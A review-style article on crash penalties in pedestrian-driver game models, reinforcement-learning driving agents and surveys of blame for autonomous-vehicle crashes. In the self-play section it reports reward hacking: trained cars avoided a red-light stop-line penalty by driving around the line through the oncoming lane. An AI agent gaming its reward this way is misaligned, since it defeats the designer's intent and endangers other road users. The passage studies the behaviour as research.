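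The mild conflict payoffs lead to strange predictions at dangerous moments. In one worked example, a car 12 metres away at 31 km/h will arrive in 1.4 seconds. The model puts the probability that the driver yields at almost zero, yet it predicts that the pedestrian will step out 31% of the time. Zhang and Fricker suggest using these probabilities for real-time risk warnings when automated vehicles approach crosswalks. It would be sensible to check first how often people really step out in front of a car that close.

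They also predicted that the rate of conflict would barely change if every car approached 10% faster, because drivers would yield less and pedestrians would respond by crossing less. Changes in the car's distance had a larger effect, so they suggest speed humps some way before the crosswalk.

Zhang, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicles, Pedestrians, and E-bikes*, let the danger vary from one encounter to the next. They filmed three junctions in Ningbo, China, where right-turning vehicles and e-bikes cut across people going straight on, and analysed 503 encounters in which the two parties reached the same spot within 6 seconds of each other. A player who goes gains an amount that depends on their own speed divided by their distance from the conflict zone. If both go, each also loses an amount that depends on the other's speed divided by distance. Speed divided by distance is 1 divided by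 time to arrival, so this loss is essentially the risk term from the Leeds simulators.

Pedestrians were clearly less willing to cross when a vehicle was approaching quickly. The weight drivers put on a pedestrian's approach had the expected sign but wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero, while the weight they put on an e-bike rider's approach clearly was.

Drivers yielded in 65% of these encounters, so the result does not mean that they are indifferent to hitting pedestrians. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to pedestrians' low speed, which makes them little threat to a driver's own safety. The form of the model probably contributes too. A driver who dreads hitting anyone, however slowly they are walking, will yield more often in general, and much of that would appear in the model's constant payoff for yielding instead of in its danger term.

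Zhang and colleagues also estimated λ, which was lower for e-bikes meeting vehicles (4.4) or pedestrians (2.2) than for vehicles meeting pedestrians (5.3). They attribute the lower values to less rational behaviour around e-bikes. However, the comparison is hard to interpret because λ always multiplies the weights in their equations, so the data can't determine λ unless something else fixes the scale of the weights.

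Ezzati Amini, Abouelela and colleagues (2024), in *A game-theoretic approach for modelling pedestrian–vehicle conflict resolutions in uncontrolled traffic environments*, treated danger as either present or absent. They studied 120 conflicts on a shared street in Hamburg and 158 at a mid-block crossing in Surat, India. For each combination of manoeuvres, a separate formula predicts whether the two parties would come critically close, and the payoff includes a fixed loss for danger only if they would. Other terms cover the effort of slowing down or swerving, the size of the pedestrian's group and the right of way.

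In this model, one party moves first and the other sees that move before responding, so it can weigh its own losses against it. The model identified the actual combination of manoeuvres in 83% of the test cases in Hamburg and 66% in Surat. Its overall accuracy was about 96% at both sites, but that figure also counts every combination the model correctly rejected. Each encounter had eight possible combinations in Hamburg and sixteen in Surat, so rejecting all of them would still give an accuracy of 88% and 94%, respectively.

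### What data with almost no crashes can identify

Collisions are so rare that each study has to use something else in place of a crash.

| Study | Data | What represents the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Kalantari and colleagues | 32 pairs in linked simulators | 1 divided by the car's time to arrival |
| Zhang and Fricker | 1,437 campus encounters | A fixed payoff when both go |
| Zhang and colleagues | 503 encounters in Ningbo | The other party's speed divided by distance |
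| Ezzati Amini and colleagues | 278 conflicts in Hamburg and Surat | A fixed loss for a predicted critical conflict |

The fitted weights therefore show how people trade time against closeness. If a second of delay has a weight of 0.1 in Kalantari and colleagues' payoffs, it counts for as much as the difference between a car 5 seconds away and one 3.3 seconds away, because 1/3.3 − 1/5 is about 0.1. The weights help predict who will go first, but they can't be extended to an actual collision. As the time to arrival approaches zero, 1 divided by that time grows without limit, so the size of the penalty at contact comes from the formula rather than from people's behavior.

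Adding an explicit crash penalty to the model doesn't solve the problem, because a choice reveals only the penalty multiplied by the perceived chance of a crash. A pedestrian who steps out to save 2 seconds might think the chance of a crash is one in a thousand and a crash is as bad as losing 1,500 seconds, or that the chance is one in a billion and a crash is as bad as losing 1.5 billion seconds. The laboratory estimates in seconds avoid this only by assuming that players know the odds.

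People also misjudge speeds and can't stop or start instantly. *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (2025) compares simulated road users, with and without such limits, to data from a real unsignalised crossing. If a pedestrian steps out because she misjudged the car's speed, a payoff model without these limits will treat her as someone who doesn't much mind the risk.

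Street recordings also provide only correlations. *Testing the Validity of Multiparticipant Distributed Simulation for Understanding and Modeling Road User Interaction*, by Kalantari, Lin and colleagues, gives this as a reason for using simulators. A driver may speed up because a pedestrian looks hesitant, while the pedestrian may hesitate because the driver is speeding up. The speed in the payoff formula is then partly a result of the interaction it is supposed to explain.

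None of these fits can show an extra penalty for machine error, because people were driving the vehicles. But Kalantari and colleagues already increase the risk term for whoever lacks priority, and Arbis and Dixit let payoffs differ between classes of vehicle. With enough recorded encounters, a modeller could estimate a separate crash term for AVs in the same way.

That term would be harder to interpret. If it were fitted to the AV's choices, it would reflect how the developer programmed the car. If it were fitted to the pedestrian's choices, it would combine her feelings about being hit by a machine with her expectation that it will stop. Neither would measure whether the public finds a machine's crash less acceptable, which was Michieli and Badia's reason for adding 100 points to the AV's penalty.

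## Crash penalties in driving agents trained by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an engineer chooses the payoffs, and a program learns by trial and error to behave in whatever way earns the most. Researchers therefore know the crash penalty exactly, whereas with a fitted model they have to infer it from behaviour. They can also change the penalty and see how the program's behaviour changes.

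### How an agent learns from rewards

In reinforcement learning, the program that learns is called the agent. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns its observations into actions. In many driving simulators, the agent receives the positions and speeds of nearby road users about ten times a second, and each time it chooses how to steer and accelerate. The simulator then moves the traffic forward and gives the agent a reward, which might be 1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision and 0 at every other step. The sum of the rewards over a trip is called the return.

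An untrained agent acts more or less at random. Training compares the result of each action with the return the agent expected, and makes the action more likely if it turned out better and less likely if it turned out worse. After millions of repetitions, the policy earns high returns without anyone having written rules for how to drive.

The crash penalty serves as a payoff because it puts a collision on the same scale as progress and delay. Training raises the agent's own return, so the penalty directly affects the behavior of the agent that receives it. In self-play, where copies of the same policy also drive the other cars, those cars adapt too, so penalties can have equilibrium effects in addition to the direct one.

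The simplest crash penalty is a fixed number for any collision. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, object that this penalises a minor bump as much as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Some reward functions penalise hitting a person more than hitting an object. Another gives a collision a reward of −x(v² + 0.5), where v is the vehicle's speed and x is a constant. If x is 1, the penalty is 4.5 at 2 metres per second and 100.5 at 10 metres per second.

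### The crash rate at which driving stops being worthwhile

Suppose a successful trip has a return of S, standing still has a return of I and a trip with a crash has a return of −L. If the probability of a crash is c, driving has an average return of S(1 − c) − Lc. This equals I when

c = (S − I) / (S + L).

This crash rate is the indifference point. Driving has a higher expected reward than standing still when the crash rate is below this point, and a lower one when it is above. If S is 1, I is 0 and L is 99, the indifference point is one crash in 100 trips.

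In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied this test to published research. They reviewed 19 papers and examined ten closely, mostly by writing to the researchers for missing details. For nine of the ten, they had enough information to score three imaginary trips: one that succeeds, one that ends in a crash halfway, and one in which the vehicle stays parked.

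Seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash above staying parked. For these, the formula gives an indifference point above 100%, so driving off would be worthwhile even if a crash were certain. This can happen because the vehicle collects rewards for progress before it crashes, and the rewards for half a trip can outweigh the penalty. It can also happen because waiting is penalized. If an agent loses 1 point for every second it stands behind an obstacle and 10 for hitting it, crashing scores better than waiting more than ten seconds.

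Knox and colleagues then converted the indifference points into kilometres per collision:

(p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip,

where p is 1 − c, the share of trips that succeed. The fraction is the number of successful trips for each crash, and the 0.5 adds the half trip before the crash. With one-kilometre trips and a crash on one trip in 100, the result is 99.5 kilometres.

They compared these distances with police-reported collisions among US drivers. They also made a rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 to 17 by assuming 37 times the usual risk for that age. Even under the most cautious of the nine reward functions, driving was worthwhile for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as those teenagers.

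These results are dated, since the papers are from 2020 or earlier. One of the nine reward functions was for a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say it should not be judged by real-world standards. Their calculation also leaves out discounting, the usual practice of giving later rewards less weight during training. With a typical discount of 1% per step and ten steps a second, a reward nine seconds away counts for about 40% of its value.

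The penalties were probably so mild because researchers chose whatever values helped training. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent learned to drive acceptably. A penalty chosen this way may have little to do with how bad a crash is.

### Why a heavy penalty can teach an agent to stand still

One practical reason to keep crash penalties mild is that a severe penalty can stop an agent from learning to drive. Suppose a novice agent crashes on half its trips, and the reward is 1 for a success and −999 for a crash. Driving then has an average return of −499, while standing still has a return of 0. The agent learns to stay parked, which is the right decision given how badly it drives. But a parked agent gets no practice, so it never becomes good enough to drive.

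Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small crash penalty and raising it as the agent improves, until it reaches the value the designer wants on real roads. In the invented numbers below, a success is worth 1 and standing still is worth 0.

| Agent's current crash rate | Crash penalty | Indifference point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 67% |
| 5% | 9 | 10% |
| 0.05% | 999 | 0.1% |

Driving is worthwhile at every stage, so the agent keeps practising. The early penalties are only there to help the agent learn, and the designer should base the final penalty on the risk that would be acceptable in real traffic.

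In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) describe how an agent learns to freeze. An agent that moves at random hits the edge of the road far more often than it reaches its goal, so nearly all its early experience leads to penalties. Training makes the actions that led to those penalties less likely, including accelerating, until the agent stays still in the road. They recommend enough random exploration for the agent to reach its goal occasionally.

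Another option is to have no crash penalty and remove agents from the simulation when they collide. An agent that crashes then loses only the reward it would have received at its goal. The indifference point of such a reward function is 100%, since moving is better than standing still unless a crash is certain. Cornelisse and colleagues nevertheless expect agents to learn to reach their goals without colliding.

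### A reward function that rates a crash above standing still

Cornelisse and colleagues trained an agent that gets 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for each collision and 0.75 for leaving the road. Standing still earns nothing. If a crash ended the trip, driving toward the goal and standing still would have the same expected reward when the chance of a crash was 1/1.75, or 57%.

In their simulation, however, the trip continues after a crash. An agent that hits one car and still reaches its goal has a return of 0.25, which is better than the 0 for standing still. By this measure, the reward function has the same flaw that Knox and colleagues found in seven of the nine they examined. A second collision lowers the return to −0.5, and only then is the trip worse than standing still.

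The agent drives far better than this suggests. In 10,000 scenarios not used in training, agents reached their goals 99.8% of the time and 0.44% collided. Excluding agents that started next to their goals raises the collision rate to about 0.5%, or roughly one crash per 30 minutes of driving, since each scenario lasts nine seconds.

An agent can avoid most crashes with little loss of reward. If it brakes briefly and then reaches its goal, it gets 1 instead of 0.25, so even a small penalty makes braking worthwhile. The indifference point compares driving only with not driving. It shows how much risk an agent maximizing the reward would accept if there were no safer way to make the trip, but it doesn't predict how often a trained agent will crash.

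Cornelisse and colleagues built this agent to serve as a simulated road user for testing AVs, not to control a real car. It is an improvement for that purpose, since the leading models that imitate recorded drivers collided in 5 to 6% of scenarios.

A reward function for real roads would need a very different crash penalty. Cornelisse and colleagues cite a rate of about one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres for US drivers. If an agent earns 1 for each one-kilometre trip and nothing for standing still, the penalty would have to be about 800,000 for the agent to be indifferent between driving and standing still at that crash rate.

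### One network with many crash penalties

If every car in self-play has the same reward weights, the agent meets only drivers like itself. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a more varied population in a simulator called GigaFlow. Their agents drove 1.6 billion simulated kilometres without using human driving data, and the resulting policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents.

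One study used reward conditioning, which means training one agent under many reward weights and telling it which weights apply. Every car gets its own random weights at the start of each episode. One car may have a large penalty for crashing and a small one for drifting out of its lane, while another has the opposite. Because the weights are part of the network's input, an engineer can set them after training to get a cautious or an aggressive driver from the same network.

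Several projects had adopted the method by 2026. The simulator *Pictura* (2026) draws new values for most reward weights in every episode. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with random reward weights, then used it to teach a second agent that drives from camera images. The second agent averaged a driving score of 38.5 in HUGSIM, a photorealistic driving simulator, compared with 35.7 for a similar model trained on human driving. The two models' training differed in too many ways to attribute this small gap to the crash penalty.

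Two of the 2026 projects use crash penalties that grow with speed, v, in metres per second. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) uses −(α + 0.1v), where α is a random number between 0 and 3. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) uses −C(1 + 0.1v), where C is between 0 and 1. At 10 metres per second, the first penalty ranges from 1 to 4 and the second from 0 to 2. Only the second formula can produce moving cars that lose almost nothing by crashing, which happens when C is near 0.

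Sisask and colleagues trained their agents on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the system in a real vehicle. The agents learned some sensible driving without any specific reward for it. In 127 of 128 scenarios where a car started in the wrong lane for its turn, it changed lanes in time. In another 63 scenarios, two cars were on course to collide at a junction, and one of them gave way every time.

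The wrong car often gave way. The car on the main road yielded 59% of the time, even though the other car had a yield line in front of it. When Sisask and colleagues hid these lines from the agents, the result changed in only one scenario. As in the game of Chicken, a crash penalty gives two cars a reason to avoid each other but doesn't determine which should go first.

The car's behaviour at crosswalks was also inconsistent. When a pedestrian was already crossing, the car stopped before the crosswalk in 14% of cases, passed behind the pedestrian in 71%, and cut across in front in 15%.

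Cars lost points for touching the stop line during a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, and some cars drove around it through the oncoming lane. This is an example of reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high return in a way the designer didn't intend. Driving around the line accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected. Most of the others occurred because the training and test simulators differed in what counted as running a red light.

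The random weights also give evidence of whether a crash penalty changes the behaviour of the car that receives it. About a tenth of cars had a C below 0.1, so roughly 19% of randomly chosen pairs would include at least one such car, but these cars were involved in 49% of collisions. A similar weight for hitting the edge of the road made a clear difference near zero and none above 0.25. Sisask and colleagues suggest that a car gains so little by hitting the edge that even a modest penalty outweighs the gain.

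### Why a tenfold cut had so little effect

Distelzweig and colleagues lowered a trained agent's crash penalty weight, α, from 3 to 0.3 and left the other weights in its "normal" driving profile unchanged. In 1,000 difficult scenarios among cars that followed simple rules for keeping their distance, the share in which the agent caused a collision rose from 3.7% to 4.9%.

That is 12 more crashes per 1,000 scenarios. If the two sets of runs were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in five. But both sets used the same scenarios, which probably reduces the noise. Changing three weights unrelated to crashes also moved the rate by only 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points. The effect is probably real, but it is surprisingly small for a tenfold cut.

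Part of the explanation is that the full penalty fell by a factor of about three, not ten, because the speed term, 0.1v, stayed the same. At the agent's average speed of 8.95 metres per second, the penalty fell from 3.9 to 1.2. A crash also ends the trip, so the agent loses the reward of 1 for reaching its goal. This brings the total loss from a crash to 4.9 before the change and 2.2 after it. Counting only these rewards, the indifference point rose from 20% to 46%, and both values are far above the actual crash rate.

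Another penalty also discouraged crashes. The agent loses 0.1 for every tenth of a second in which it is less than three seconds from hitting the car ahead, so three seconds of driving that close adds up to the original α. Removing this penalty raised the collision rate by 1.1 percentage points, almost as much as cutting α did.

Much of the rest probably depends on the agent's skill. A penalty can deter an agent from risks it recognises, but it can't prevent crashes the agent doesn't predict. Distelzweig and colleagues tested another agent, which had fixed reward weights, in the same 1,000 scenarios with different kinds of traffic.

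| Other traffic | Scenarios in which the agent caused a collision |
|---|---|
| Cars with the same kind of self-play policy | 0.5% |
| Cars following simple rules | 4.0% |
| Replayed recordings of human drivers | 21.2% |

The collision rate varied by a factor of about 40 even though the crash penalty stayed the same. The agent had learned to deal with cars that drove like itself and did much worse with others. The recordings are an especially hard test because the cars in them can't react to the agent. Distelzweig and colleagues also trained an agent with extra rewards for comfort and lane keeping and an α of 3 instead of 0.5. Its gap between familiar and unfamiliar traffic was even wider.

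Training on a wider variety of maps can reduce collisions much more than a heavier penalty can. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports at-fault collision rates for agents trained without human data and driving among rule-following cars. The rate was 42.8% after training on 10 maps and 3.2% after training on 10,000.

A machine-error surcharge would therefore probably not change a trained agent's driving noticeably. With Michieli and Badia's surcharge, the penalty for hitting a cyclist who is walking is 500 instead of 400, an increase of 25%. Raising α by 25% in Distelzweig and colleagues' reward function would lower the indifference point from 20% to 18%. If a tenfold change in α shifts the collision rate by about one percentage point, 1,000 scenarios would be too few to detect the effect of a 25% increase. A surcharge could have a larger effect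 on an agent whose crash penalty started near zero.

### Capping the risk instead of pricing it

An engineer can also limit the risk an agent may take. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, combined such a limit with crash penalties. Their agent gets 25 for arriving, and loses 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. The higher penalty for hitting a more vulnerable person is sensible, but the agent also loses 15 for driving off the road. Counting only these rewards, the indifference point is a 71% chance of hitting a vehicle or about a 63% chance of hitting a pedestrian, so the penalties alone give the agent very little reason to be cautious.

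The separate safety constraint is stricter. During training, a formula estimates the risk that the planned path poses to the agent and everyone nearby by multiplying the probability of a collision by the expected harm. The harm depends on speed and mass. If a car weighing 1,500 kilograms hits a stationary pedestrian weighing 75 kilograms at 10 metres per second, the formula uses an effective collision speed of 9.5 metres per second for the pedestrian and 0.5 metres per second for the car.

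Li and Okhrin limit a cost that combines the average risk, how unequally people share it, and the worst possible harm. They give pedestrians no extra weight in this cost, but note that an engineer could easily add it.

The agent has to earn the highest return J it can while keeping its expected total cost D at or below a limit η. To enforce this, training maximises

J − λ(D − η),

where λ is a penalty that training adjusts as it goes. If D is above the limit, λ rises and risk becomes more expensive. If D is below it, λ falls, to zero if necessary. A cap therefore still works through a price, but the engineer chooses the limit and training finds the price.

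Li and Okhrin tested their agents in 75 new scenarios from recorded traffic. The table shows the average risk to other road users.

| How training treated risk | Risk to others |
|---|---|
| Crash penalties only | 0.398 |
| Cost subtracted from the reward | 0.158 |
| Cost capped at 1.0 | 0.099 |
| Cost capped at 0.75 | 0.088 |
| Cost capped at 0.6 | 0.071 |

The agent penalized only for crashes created by far the most risk, because near misses carried no penalty. In one left turn, it came within 0.4 seconds of a collision.

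The advantage of capping risk over subtracting it from the reward is less certain. Li and Okhrin's full agent remembers recent moments and practises rare dangerous situations more often. With the same cap of 0.6, a version without the memory scored 0.213 and one without the extra practice scored 0.165, both slightly worse than subtracting the risk. The measured risk is close to zero most of the time, so an agent sees few examples from which to learn how to stay under the cap. Li and Okhrin also report only one result for subtraction, and a heavier weight on the risk might have reduced the advantage of capping.

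A limit can be easier to justify than a penalty if it is in meaningful units. An engineer could compare a limit on crashes per kilometre with the record of human drivers. A limit of 0.6 on a mixture of risk, inequality and harm can't be checked against a similar benchmark, so it is as hard to interpret as a penalty of 15. Once risk is below the limit, the agent also has no incentive to reduce it further, apart from any penalties that remain in the reward.

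This kind of cap applies to an average, so it doesn't rule out any particular dangerous manoeuvre. Some systems therefore check each decision before the vehicle acts on it. PlusAI (2026), a developer of self-driving trucks, uses a learned planner to propose several paths and a separate safety layer to screen them for collisions.

Distelzweig and colleagues tested a similar combination. A rule-based planner proposes 15 paths and scores any it predicts will end in a collision as zero. If every path scores zero, the system scores the learned agent's eight highest-rated actions in a similar way. The zero score means that good progress or a comfortable ride can't make up for a predicted collision, whereas a large enough reward can outweigh any finite crash penalty.

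Among rule-following cars, this cut the rate of at-fault collisions from 4.0% to 0.8%, while the share of trips that reached their goal fell from 80.2% to 76.7%. With replayed human traffic, the system still caused a collision in 11.5% of scenarios. It checks for collisions as if other cars will keep their current speed and direction, so it can miss a collision with a car that brakes or turns.

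## Surveys and judgement experiments: are machine crashes judged more harshly?

Michieli and Badia added 100 points to the AV's crash penalty because they believed that society accepts a machine's error less readily than a person's. Psychologists and legal scholars have tested similar claims by describing a crash to people and varying who was driving. Most of these experiments find that people judge a machine driving alone more harshly than a human driver. But when a person and a machine share the controls and both make a mistake, people tend to blame the person more.

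### Four things a study can measure

"More harshly" can refer to several different judgements, and only some of them could serve as a payoff.

| Question | What it measures | Possible use in a model |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was this crash? | Severity | Society's loss from a crash |
| How much is the driver to blame? | Blame | None, unless blame leads to some cost |
| How much should the victim receive? | Compensation | The owner's or manufacturer's loss |
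| How many crashes would you accept? | Tolerated risk | A limit on the crash rate |

Judged severity is the measure closest to Michieli and Badia's argument. If people regard the same injury as worse when a machine causes it, a modeller who counts society's loss has some reason to raise the penalty. Compensation suits a model in which the vehicle's payoff represents a company's loss, because the company pays it.

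Blame is harder to use because it depends on what everyone else did and can shift from a driver to a manufacturer without the crash being any better or worse.

A tolerated crash rate is a limit, like the caps that engineers put on the risk a trained agent may take. Turning it into a penalty requires an extra assumption. Suppose people would accept 47 deaths a year from human drivers but only 10 from AVs. If they care only about the number of deaths multiplied by how bad each one is, they must consider a death caused by an AV 4.7 times as bad. But the 4.7 may also partly reflect doubt that the AVs would kill only 10 people, or a belief that AVs offer less benefit.

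### When the machine drives alone

Liu, Du and Xu (2019) had participants read about a crash involving either a self-driving car or a human driver, and asked them how severe it was. *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2022) reports that the self-driving car's crash provoked more negative feelings, and that participants rated it as more serious and less acceptable, even when it was fatal and even when the self-driving car hadn't caused it. A death is equally bad for the victim in both versions, so these ratings must include something besides the injury, perhaps worry about other cars running the same software.

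Hidalgo and colleagues (2021) studied crashes that began with bad luck, such as a falling tree or a pedestrian running into the road. One group of 150 to 200 Americans judged a human driver and another group judged a driverless car. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that these participants considered the driverless car's action more harmful and less morally right, and held the car more responsible. Hidalgo and colleagues' best-known conclusion, drawn from many kinds of scenario, is that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. That doesn't fully explain how participants judged the car crashes, because they also thought the driverless car had acted more intentionally than the human.

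Chu and colleagues ran an experiment with 259 people in China in November 2023. In the scenario, either a supermarket's delivery driver or a fully automated vehicle lost control and killed a pedestrian after swerving to avoid a car that had suddenly changed lanes. On a scale from 1 to 10, blame averaged 6.73 for the automated vehicle and 5.24 for the human driver.

The effect size, Cohen's d, was 0.59, which means the gap between the groups was 0.59 times the typical spread of answers within a group. This is a clear difference, but the two groups' answers overlapped a lot. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one judging the machine would give the higher rating about 66% of the time.

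The wording probably accounts for some of the difference. In the machine version, participants rated "the automated driving system and its manufacturer" together, while in the human version they rated only the driver, not the supermarket that employed him or her. People may have blamed the machine more partly because the question included a company.

Negative feelings were almost identical in the two groups (7.38 for the machine and 7.43 for the human), so a stronger emotional reaction can't explain the extra blame here. Chu and colleagues also gave the same scenario to GPT-4, an older language model, which assigned blame of 6.72 to the machine and 3.80 to the human. Using GPT-4 in place of human participants would have made the gap about twice as large.

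Rachlinski and Wistrich's own experiments avoid the problem with the company, because the same taxi firm was the defendant whether a person or a computer was driving. The participants were 967 trial judges, most of them from US state courts. In the scenario, glare from a mirrored building interfered with either the driver's vision or the car's sensors, and the taxi hit a pedestrian. The judges read that self-driving and human-driven cars had similar accident rates.

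In one experiment, 531 judges divided the fault for a collision between a taxi and a jaywalking pedestrian who had glanced at her phone. On average, they assigned the taxi 52% of the fault when it drove itself and 43% when a person drove it. Under the rules in these judges' states, a pedestrian who is more than half at fault recovers nothing. As a result, 67% of the judges would have awarded the pedestrian some money in the self-driving version, compared with 51% in the human version.

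In the other experiment, the taxi company had accepted full liability and 436 judges had to set damages for pain and suffering. Those who gave a figure awarded an average of $330,000 against the self-driving taxi and $256,000 against the human-driven one. The median was $100,000 in both versions, and the averages differed because of the extremes. Nine judges awarded nothing in the self-driving version, compared with 21 in the human version, and awards of a million dollars or more were somewhat more common against the self-driving taxi. A statistical test suited to such skewed data still found a significant difference.

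An AV can also attract blame for a crash that another driver caused. In a driving-simulator study that Rachlinski and Wistrich describe, another car clearly caused the collision. People who drove manually blamed the other car, while people who used an automated driving feature blamed the automation.

De Freitas and colleagues propose a reason for such reactions. According to PAVE's *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, a summary of their work, people notice that the person in the AV was not in control and imagine how things might have gone if that person had been. Someone might think that an alert driver would have braked in time, even though the other car ran the red light. This thought comes less easily when a person was already driving.

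*Humans, machines, and double standards?* (2023) studied dilemmas in which any choice leads to harm, and found that people generally considered a human driver's action more permissible than an AV's. One explanation it offers is that participants can imagine being the driver with a split second to decide more easily than they can imagine being the machine.

### When a person shares the controls

The main evidence in the other direction comes from *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020). The study described cars with a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either driver could be a person or a machine. Tesla's Autopilot is roughly a machine driver with a human backup, and Toyota's Guardian is a human driver with a machine backup.

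In some scenarios, the main driver was steering safely and the second driver swerved into a pedestrian. People blamed whichever driver had made the mistake. Making the mistake raised a driver's rating by about 60 points out of 100. Being human rather than a machine raised it by only two or three points, which Awad and colleagues could not reliably distinguish from zero.

In other scenarios, the main driver headed towards a pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in. Both drivers had made a mistake, and participants blamed the human more. The table shows the difference in blame in five studies of Americans.

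| Scenario | Participants | Extra blame for the human (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Short description | 786 | 16.9 |
| Short description, repeated | 382 | 17.5 |
| Choice between hitting one person and five | 389 | 3.6 |
| Realistic newspaper article | 375 | 10.7 |
| Newspaper article, nationally representative sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

All three results went in the same direction, but the last was much smaller than the first two. It comes from the largest and most representative sample, so it is probably the best estimate for the American public. A gap of 2.6 points is statistically clear with 2,000 people but hardly matters in practice.

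Machines were blamed less when a human shared the driving. When a machine was the only driver, it and its maker received an average blame rating of 75.6. This fell to 59.5 when the machine had a human backup, and to 48.5 when the machine was the backup to a human. These results are consistent with the harsher judgements of machines that drive alone. A modeller could reasonably assume an extra collision penalty for a driverless taxi and none for a car with a supervising driver.

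Other work on partly automated cars appears to contradict Awad and colleagues' result because it compares different crashes. The Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* summarises research by Liu and Du (2022). In their experiments, either the person or the automation caused the crash, and each participant judged only one version. Chu and colleagues reanalysed the data from one of these experiments, with 325 people in China. Blame averaged 7.92 when the automation was at fault and 7.42 when the driver was, with an effect size of 0.27. Awad and colleagues' result concerns a single crash in which both were at fault, so participants could compare the person and the machine directly.

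The results still disagree slightly, because Awad and colleagues found no reliable difference between humans and machines when only one of them erred. Liu and Du's wording combined the automation with its manufacturer, which may have been enough to produce a half-point difference on a ten-point scale. The difference in countries could also matter.

The list of parties that participants may blame can reverse the result. In *From Trolley to Autonomous Vehicle* (2016), 120 American adults read about a crash and held an at-fault human driver more responsible than an at-fault self-driving car. Rachlinski and Wistrich cite the same experiment as evidence of greater blame for AVs, because participants assigned more responsibility to the manufacturer and the government. Both descriptions are accurate, and whether the AV received more blame depends on whether the manufacturer's share counts as the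 AV's.

In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, 396 people assigned blame to five parties: the user, the pedestrian, the vehicle, the manufacturer and the government. For fully autonomous vehicles, they put little blame on users and a lot on manufacturers and the government. Blame was similar for mild and severe crashes, except that the government received more for severe ones. If blame barely changes with how badly someone is hurt, a modeller can't use it to measure how bad a crash is.

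Blame can also fall on people who had little chance of preventing a crash. *Who's to blame when partially automated vehicles crash?* (Young, 2022) describes an online study in which drivers of partly automated cars got most of the blame, although the researchers argued that these drivers could not reasonably have avoided the crashes.

### How much safer people say an AV must be

Surveys of tolerated risk produce much larger differences between AVs and human drivers. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China about road risks of different sizes, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. Half of the participants imagined traffic with human drivers, and half imagined traffic with self-driving vehicles.

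Fewer people accept a risk as it becomes more frequent. Liu, Yang and Xu plotted this decline for each type of vehicle, then compared the frequencies that the same share of people would accept. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey in South Korea and analysed the results together with the Chinese data. Half of the Korean participants would accept a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100,000 from human drivers, but only about 1 in 450,000 from self-driving vehicles.

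| Harm | Times safer than human drivers, South Korea | Times safer than human drivers, China |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 |

These are averages over several acceptance levels. They probably give a fair idea of the gap between the two kinds of vehicle, but the absolute risks can't be literal limits on what people will tolerate. South Korea's actual rate of road deaths was about eight times the rate that half of its participants said they would accept from human drivers, and China's was about 90 times, yet people in both countries still use the roads.

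In another experiment, Liu, Wang and Vincent asked 292 Chinese students to imagine taking a taxi that was as safe as human drivers are on average. Those who imagined a self-driving taxi were less willing to accept the risk. Lower trust in the vehicle explained this, rather than fear or dread. If the students doubted that the car was as safe as described, they were reacting to a higher perceived chance of a crash. A model should represent that by changing the crash probability, which is a separate term, rather than by increasing the crash penalty.

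Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, investigated another reason, that most people think they drive unusually well. In a representative sample of 1,745 Americans, the median participant believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. To such a person, an AV that is 10% safer than the average driver would seem less safe than their own driving, and only 11% of participants were willing to ride in one.

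Someone who believes they have 66% fewer accidents than average would need an AV about three times as safe as the average driver to match their own supposed record. People can therefore demand a much safer AV without believing that a machine's crash is worse than a human driver's.

At higher safety levels, people were also more willing to ride with a human driver than in an equally safe AV. Shariff and colleagues attribute this to algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm even when it performs at least as well as a person.

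The first survey didn't let people describe themselves as worse than average, so a second survey had 896 Americans rank themselves against other drivers instead. The median participant claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers. The second survey's question about AVs was rather confusing, however, because being 50% safer than the average driver is not the same as being safer than 50% of drivers. The introduction explained what it meant for a car to be 10% or 50% safer than the average human, but participants then had to say what percentage of drivers it should outperform.

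In a third study, in May 2018, Shariff and colleagues told half of the 1,925 participants that people tend to overrate themselves. This lowered their ranking of their own driving from 73 to 61. It also lowered the standard they set for human taxi drivers, but had no clear effect on the standard they set for AVs. People who rate their own driving highly also tend to demand safer AVs, but the high rating may not be the cause.

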